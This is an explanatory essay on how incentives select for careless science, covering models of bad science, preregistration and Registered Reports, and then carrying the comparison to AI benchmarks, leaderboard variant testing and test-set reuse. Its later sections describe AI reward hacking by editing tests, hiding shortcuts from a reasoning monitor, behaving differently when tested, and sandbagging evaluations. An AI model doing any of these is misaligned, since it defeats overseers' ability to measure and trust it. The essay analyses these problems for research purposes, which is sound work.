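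Gelman, in a blog post also titled *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, liked the argument more than the model. He objected to sorting findings into true and false, as he had with Ioannidis, and wanted the model to include effects that vary in size. Smaldino replied that he also found the dichotomy unsatisfying and had used it as a rhetorical device. Gelman still expected other models to lead to similar conclusions. He also saw an advantage in an explanation without villains, because researchers who associate p-hacking with bad people tend to conclude that their own work is fine.

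In the comments he raised a more damaging point, that scientists compete for impact, not quantity. He wrote that almost anyone would prefer one paper in a top journal to five in lesser ones. Smaldino and McElreath had considered this, and thought that prestige would make things worse by favouring surprising results, which are more likely to be false. That is plausible, but their model doesn't show it. If top journals also required larger studies, selection could favour better methods instead.

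Another questionable assumption is that negative results never appear in print. If every study led to a paper, the careless lab's advantage would shrink from almost ninefold to 1.6-fold, the difference in speed alone. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, varied this assumption in a successor model where careful work takes no longer than careless work. They found that publishing negative results helps only if journals publish them nearly as readily as positive ones. The arithmetic supports this. A lab with a 67% false-positive rate still publishes about 50% more than a lab with a 5% rate if half of all negative results get published, and 6% more if nine in ten do.

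Better peer review did little good unless it was almost perfect. Very good but imperfect review removed errors from the literature, but the labs' own false-positive rates stayed high because bad research was still just as rewarding to produce.

### A model in which good science can survive

The most serious theoretical challenge comes from Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*. In the original model, labs draw hypotheses blindly from a bag. Stewart and Plotkin let effort improve the draw, on the grounds that a lab that reads the literature and works out its theory will pick better ideas. The probability that a hypothesis is true becomes

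P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

which rises from b₀ at minimum effort towards b₁ at very high effort. They set b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%. Effort now increased, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed. When they instead gave every lab 25% hypotheses for free, careless science took over as before. So good hypotheses alone are not enough, and labs have to work for them.

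The careful state can be stable because a fairly careful lab that cuts its effort slightly starts testing worse hypotheses, while its methods are still strict enough to reject most of them. It therefore publishes less. But the careless state is always stable too, so a field that has reached it will stay there. Replication often makes the careful state easier to reach in a field that has some theory, but it cannot rescue a field that has none.

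The good state is stable in the model only because labs change their methods in small steps, and a lab that cuts its effort slightly will publish less. A lab that gave up all care at once could publish far more. By Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, a lab with maximally powerful methods and minimum effort confirms every hypothesis and publishes one paper per step, while a careful lab publishes fewer than 0.3. Real labs can change quickly, for example by adopting a tool that produces careless papers with almost no effort.

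### Publication pressure in real data

Direct evidence that pressure to publish corrupts research is weaker than one might expect. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 retracted papers and 2,226 corrected ones with neighbouring papers from the same journals. Retractions usually follow misconduct, whereas corrections mostly come from authors honestly fixing mistakes. Productive and highly cited authors were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to correct one. The exception was that, in one of the two main analyses, retractions were more likely in countries that pay researchers cash for individual papers.

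*Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* (2022) notes that academics widely believe pressure increases misconduct, but studies of the literature have repeatedly failed to find the expected correlation. A survey of 244 researchers in Ethiopia, *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University in Ethiopia* (2025), did link pressure to self-reported misconduct, with an odds ratio of 3.18. But the 95% interval ran from 1.02 to 9.95, so the true link could be negligible.

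These results count against the idea that pressure to publish leads scientists to commit fraud. They count much less against Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which labs never commit fraud. An underpowered study with a flexible analysis breaks no rule and rarely leads to a retraction. Still, if the most productive labs were the most careless, one might expect them to have somewhat more retractions, and Fanelli and colleagues found the reverse.

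A recent surge of papers looks more like what the model describes. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on thousands of people's diets, blood tests and illnesses, which anyone can search for correlations. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Spick et al., 2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor in these data to a single health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October. Many used only some of the available years or participants without a clear reason, and the papers did not account for the false positives that so many tests would produce.

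Spick and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills (companies that sell ready-made papers) are responsible. The timing fits, but a count of papers can't show who wrote them or why. In the model's terms, a study now takes almost no work, which most benefits labs that don't mind publishing flukes.

### Preregistration leaves the target in place

A reform can change what scientists must achieve to get published and hired, or only restrict how they may achieve it.

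Preregistration restricts how researchers can reach a result by having them fix their hypotheses and analyses in public before they see the data. But a journal can still reject the paper if the result is null. Researchers also have an incentive to leave the plan vague or depart from it, and many do. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams checked 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Fifty of the 67 reports concerned preregistered work. In 42 of those, the article departed from its plan, and in 17 it disclosed none of the changes.

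Some of these departures may have been improvements. The plans were also least specific about the choices that give p-hackers the most freedom. More than 90% named the main outcome and the statistical model, but only a little over half listed the control variables, and fewer than half described how the researchers would clean the data.

The teams also tried to reproduce the published numbers from the original data, which is easier than replicating a study with new data. They fully succeeded for 58.2% of articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but for only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The raw data or the cleaning code was often missing. Researchers decide whom to exclude and how to construct their variables when they turn the raw data into the final dataset, so the steps that give them the most freedom are also the hardest for readers to check.

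Researchers who use language models to label their data can get around preregistration. They can try prompts on an existing model until one gives the answer they want, then preregister that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to running their analysis on the first suitable model released after they register. In the paper's data, the median wait for such a model would have been about ten days.

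They tested this on two questions with known answers: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (it should be none), and how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories than the first (about half the time). Prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one of 20 models failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In their own preregistered test, six of seven failed to carry over.

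The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted 53 or more "second day" answers out of 100 as a false effect. A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 flips about 31% of the time, so a fluke would fail to recur about 69% of the time by chance. The new model may provide little more than a fresh draw, but ordinary preregistration cannot guarantee one here. The researcher still needs a significant result to get published.

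### Registered Reports remove one target

In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish whatever they find if they follow the plan, so a significant result no longer helps them get published. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025).

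*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 Registered Reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Honest testing and full publication could hardly produce a rate of 96%, because studies with a power of 0.8 would confirm only 80% of their hypotheses even if every one were true.

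Even with a 44% positive rate, most of the Registered Reports' positive results could be true. If the studies had a power of 0.9 and a 5% false-positive rate, about 46% of their hypotheses were true, and so were about 94% of their positive results. But researchers chose their format, and some may choose a Registered Report for ideas they doubt, which would exaggerate the difference between the formats.

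Ordinary preregistration seems to have a smaller effect on the share of positive results. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) describes two other comparisons, in which the share was 79% without preregistration and 64% with it, and 66% without and 48% with. Both preregistered groups included some Registered Reports, so the effect of preregistration alone may be smaller still. However, one of those comparisons found similar effect sizes in Registered Reports (0.18) and other preregistered papers (0.22), compared with a median of 0.36 in papers without preregistration.

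*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (2022) summarizes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports higher on rigour than comparable papers and no different on novelty or creativity. These ratings are evidence against the worry that guaranteed publication would make research dull.

Registered Reports don't stop universities from counting papers, so a lab can still get ahead by completing more studies, although reviewers can reject a careless design before anyone carries it out. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) complains more broadly that open-science reforms leave psychologists pursuing publishable results instead of working on problems. Even if every finding replicated, the findings together might not explain anything.

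### Paying for rigour

Funders could change what researchers are rewarded for more quickly than universities can change how they hire. Smaldino and colleagues compared several ways of awarding grants in a model where labs need money for every study. Giving grants to the labs with the most papers led to a runaway increase in false findings. A pure lottery slowed the increase but ended up just as bad, because it didn't favour careful labs and hiring still favoured prolific ones.

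Giving grants to the labs with the lowest false-positive rates worked well, especially when grants were small and labs had to keep applying. A lottery with a modest entry requirement also worked well. Excluding only labs whose false-positive rates were at least 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60% compared with a pure lottery.

The funders in the model know each lab's false-positive rate, but real funders would need a proxy for it, such as sample sizes or preregistrations. Labs would soon learn to satisfy the proxy, as many did with Simmons and colleagues' sample-size rule. Funders could at least check whether labs meet a low threshold more easily than they could rank them by rigour, and labs that meet it would have no reason to keep chasing the measure.

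### Psychology's p-values have improved

Smaldino and McElreath wrote that existing incentives would "necessarily" degrade research unless something changed. Their reviews of statistical power end in 2011, about when psychologists began to worry about replication. Bogdan (2025), in *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, examined p-values in 240,355 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024. In every subfield, the typical study now reports markedly stronger p-values, with more below .01 and fewer between .01 and .05.

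Larger samples and less p-hacking would both have this effect. So would reviewers learning to distrust a p-value of .04, because authors would then have a reason to search until they reached .01. But reaching .01 takes more searching, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. It came while universities were still evaluating researchers by counting their papers.

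## What the comparison says about AI benchmarks and evaluations

AI developers also compete on a proxy, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI models. The machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that chief executives now quote benchmark scores to shareholders. That gives developers a reason to raise the score whether or not the model gets better, much as psychologists had a reason to get p-values below .05.

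John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) make the broadest version of the comparison in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, treating academic metrics and machine learning as cases of a single phenomenon, "proxy failure". In their scheme, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats and paid residents for rat tails, so some residents began to breed rats. Similarly, universities and funders want good research and select researchers by their publications, and a training procedure selects among an AI model's possible behaviours by their score. John and colleagues argue that any such selection creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal, and that it will diverge unless something in the system prevents it. In their view, AI research has shown that this can happen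 without anyone intending to game the proxy.

Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, replied that academia is a much more advanced case than they allow. The people at the top of a business can see whether it makes a profit, and can correct the metrics they set for staff. Nobody at the top of academia can observe scientific progress as directly, so people start to mistake papers and grants for progress. By the same reasoning, AI should be better off than academia where users can easily tell whether a model works, as when it writes code that has to run. It should be no better off where users can't easily tell, which is often the case with safety.

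In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compared the errors common in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists search for statistically significant results, while machine learning researchers search for a score that beats the previous best, because that gets papers into top conferences. Machine learning researchers can choose the metric after seeing the results, and many don't say how many models they trained before the one they report. They can also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and some claimed advantages disappeared once someone tuned the older methods properly. In 2005, Ioannidis had already used AI as his example of a field that might report only its best results.

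### The best of 27 variants

The clearest example of selective reporting in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), a few companies privately tested many unreleased variants of their models there and published only the rating of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and the variant it made public took second place.

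If all 27 variants were equally good, their ratings would still differ by chance, because each is based on a limited number of votes. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the published rating would be about two standard errors too high. A single variant tested once would be overrated by at least that much only about 2% of the time.

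Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the higher rating.

LMArena had a better objection to the size of the effect. A simulation in the paper suggested that private testing could add about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, points out that this result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that it combines the gain from choosing a lucky variant with the gain from choosing a better one, which benchmarks are meant to help companies do. Counting only luck, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points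 after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal variants should score 2.25 standard errors too high, so this estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for 27 variants. If other models' scores are as close together as those of the four models between the identical copies, 10 points would move a model up two or three places.

This kind of luck also affects a rating less over time, because users keep voting after the release, which provides an automatic replication that published psychology findings don't get. LMArena said that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. If a rating pools 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, half of the bias remains, but it keeps shrinking as more votes come in.

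A model trained to please Arena voters in particular would keep its high rating however many fresh votes came in. Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data improved results by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena-style prompts, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge, so the figure doesn't apply to the Arena itself. The exact size of the gain may well not carry over, but fresh votes wouldn't remove whatever advantage the training gave.

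### Test sets that survived a decade of reuse

Researchers reuse the same questions in most benchmarks for years, although statisticians recommend setting test data aside until the final evaluation. When researchers keep a change to a model because it raised the test score, the model may have improved at the task or only on those questions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) linked this problem to Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths.

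Reusing a test set does little harm if researchers fix all their models in advance. With 10,000 test questions, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) guarantees with 95% confidence that 1,000 such models all score within 2.3 percentage points of their true accuracy. For a million models, the margin is only 3.0 points. But the guarantee no longer holds once people use earlier scores to design the next model. For example, someone could submit 1,000 sets of random guesses on 10,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote across the sets. The resulting answers would score about 60% on the test, but the same method would score 50% on new questions.

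So there was good reason to expect that popular benchmarks had stopped measuring anything useful. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, collections of labelled images that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a decade's worth of models on them.

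| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, weakest model listed | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. The newest models' scores generally fell least. If reuse of the old test had caused the drop, their scores should have fallen most, since researchers had had the most opportunity to fit those models to it. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test.

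Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found much the same in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress against one test set as often as the rules allowed, but a second set, used only once, decided the winner. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Part of the explanation is that comparing models is easier than people assumed. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) points out that it is often enough to find the best model or keep a ranking, which takes far less data than estimating every model's accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* adds that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. This makes comparisons more precise, because only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores.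 On a test of 10,000 images, two models with 75% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would differ in this way on 37.5% of images, and the difference in their scores would have a standard error of 0.6 points. If they differed on only 10%, the standard error would be 0.3 points, so luck would have less effect on which model is selected.

Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and concludes that they are good for ranking models but not for measuring them. The ranking of models on ImageNet held even when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that they had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

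### Why language models are harder to rank

These results come from a period when competing models mostly learned from the same training images. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may contain the test questions or similar ones. Nobody outside the company that trained a model knows how much of a given test it has seen, and the amount differs between models, so it can change their ranking as well as their scores. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. His remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test.

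Another weakness of rankings that combine many tasks is that adding poor models can change the order at the top. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the leaderboard uses average rank. A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two poor models join the leaderboard and happen to beat A, but not B, on the third task. A's average rank worsens to 2, and B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

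Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, found more basic problems when they reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The rest had no formal check on whether a difference was due to chance, whereas psychologists had such checks but misused them. The review also found that 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, and about half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and agreed definition. The lack of definitions is probably the most serious problem, because a stable ranking is no use if it ranks models on the wrong thing.

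### When training does the selecting

In the cases so far, people selected which variant to publish or which change to keep. Reinforcement learning also selects, by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well, just as whatever methods produced papers spread among Smaldino and McElreath's simulated labs. If a coding model can pass a test either by fixing the bug or by editing the test, training may strengthen both. Editing the test is an example of what researchers call specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which a system scores well by the stated rule without doing what the rule was meant to reward.

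Models can also learn shortcuts that are harder to notice. Hullman and colleagues describe image classifiers that relied entirely on colour and texture and ignored the shape of objects, and reading comprehension models that may not have used the text. Such simple rules can do well on a standard benchmark but fail on a harder test.

A developer who notices a shortcut can change the scoring rule, but the new rule is a proxy too. If the developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Mentions of shortcuts could then become rarer even if the model took as many as before.

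A model that kept taking shortcuts but stopped mentioning them would resemble a researcher who leaves failed analyses out of a paper. This comparison is only an interpretation, since training could produce the model's silence without any intent to conceal. A psychologist who admits to trying four analyses looks worse to a reviewer than one who tried four and mentions one. If journals punish such admissions, researchers will admit less and p-hack just as much. Simmons and colleagues' disclosure rules have the same weakness unless authors can disclose everything and still get published.

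### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a coin being tested for fairness, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested. Language models sometimes write during a safety test that they are probably being tested. This doesn't prove that they acted differently. But if a model does behave better when it recognizes a test, running more tests won't reveal the problem. It will only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. People in psychology experiments can also guess what the researcher wants, but unlike models, they haven't been trained on thousands of similar experiments.

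Inflating every score equally also does less harm to a ranking than to a test with a fixed cutoff. If every company tested 27 equally good variants and published only the best result, all their ratings would rise by about two standard errors and the order would barely change. The distortion on a leaderboard comes mostly from some companies being able to test more variants than others. The effects of p-hacking don't cancel out when every lab does it, because false hypotheses then become significant almost as often as true ones. Ioannidis's formula also transfers poorly to benchmarks, because two AI models are almost never exactly equal.

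This difference shrinks when governments attach rules to benchmark scores. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act classifies as posing systemic risks. A developer might then prefer a low score to avoid that classification. The review cites work showing that people can program models to underperform on tests, a practice called sandbagging. Scientists rarely have a reason to hide an effect they have found, so the replication crisis offers little guidance on sandbagging.

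AI research has one large advantage over the social sciences: new tests often take little effort. Recht and colleagues retested more than 60 ImageNet models with a single new set of 10,000 images. A replication in the social sciences typically needs hundreds of new participants for each claim. The advantage may not last. Hardt warns that evaluators are running out of ways to test models as the models overtake the people who write and mark the tests. AI judges tend to give higher marks to answers like their own, and when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

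### Which scientific remedies carry over

Disclosure is the easiest reform to apply to AI benchmarks. A leaderboard could publish how many variants each company tested and all their scores, so that readers could account for luck in the winning score. If companies had to agree to this before testing, they could no longer hide a bad result, much like scientists who submit a Registered Report. A second test set like Kaggle's would also help, as long as the questions stay secret and each entrant gets only one try.

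Replication helps rule out luck, but it can also confirm a mistake. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) gives the example of a model that beats its rivals in every replication because test data leaked into its training data. Preregistration suits a final comparison between finished models, but Hullman argues that requiring it for all work would penalize exploratory research, which has produced much of the progress in machine learning.

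Hullman mainly criticizes the plan to have AI systems review scientific papers by checking for such reforms. In 23 recent papers on AI review, she found proposals to score research on signs of quality that included preregistration, replicability and robustness to different analyses. She regards this as a reward-design problem, because researchers will supply whatever the reviewer checks for and neglect what it can't detect, such as better theory. Robustness checks may also offer less protection now that AI has made analyses so easy to run. Hullman cites a calculation by Fishman and Sekeres that an economics paper would now need about 7,000 of them to give the protection that about 50 used to give.

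Hullman would still let AI reviewers look for fake citations or test whether a paper's code reproduces its numbers, because a paper that fails those checks has a definite fault. Anyone who wants them to use other signals should have to state what each signal is meant to indicate and how authors are likely to adapt to it. For instance, a filter that rejected results because they held up only under some conditions might have discouraged early work on language models.
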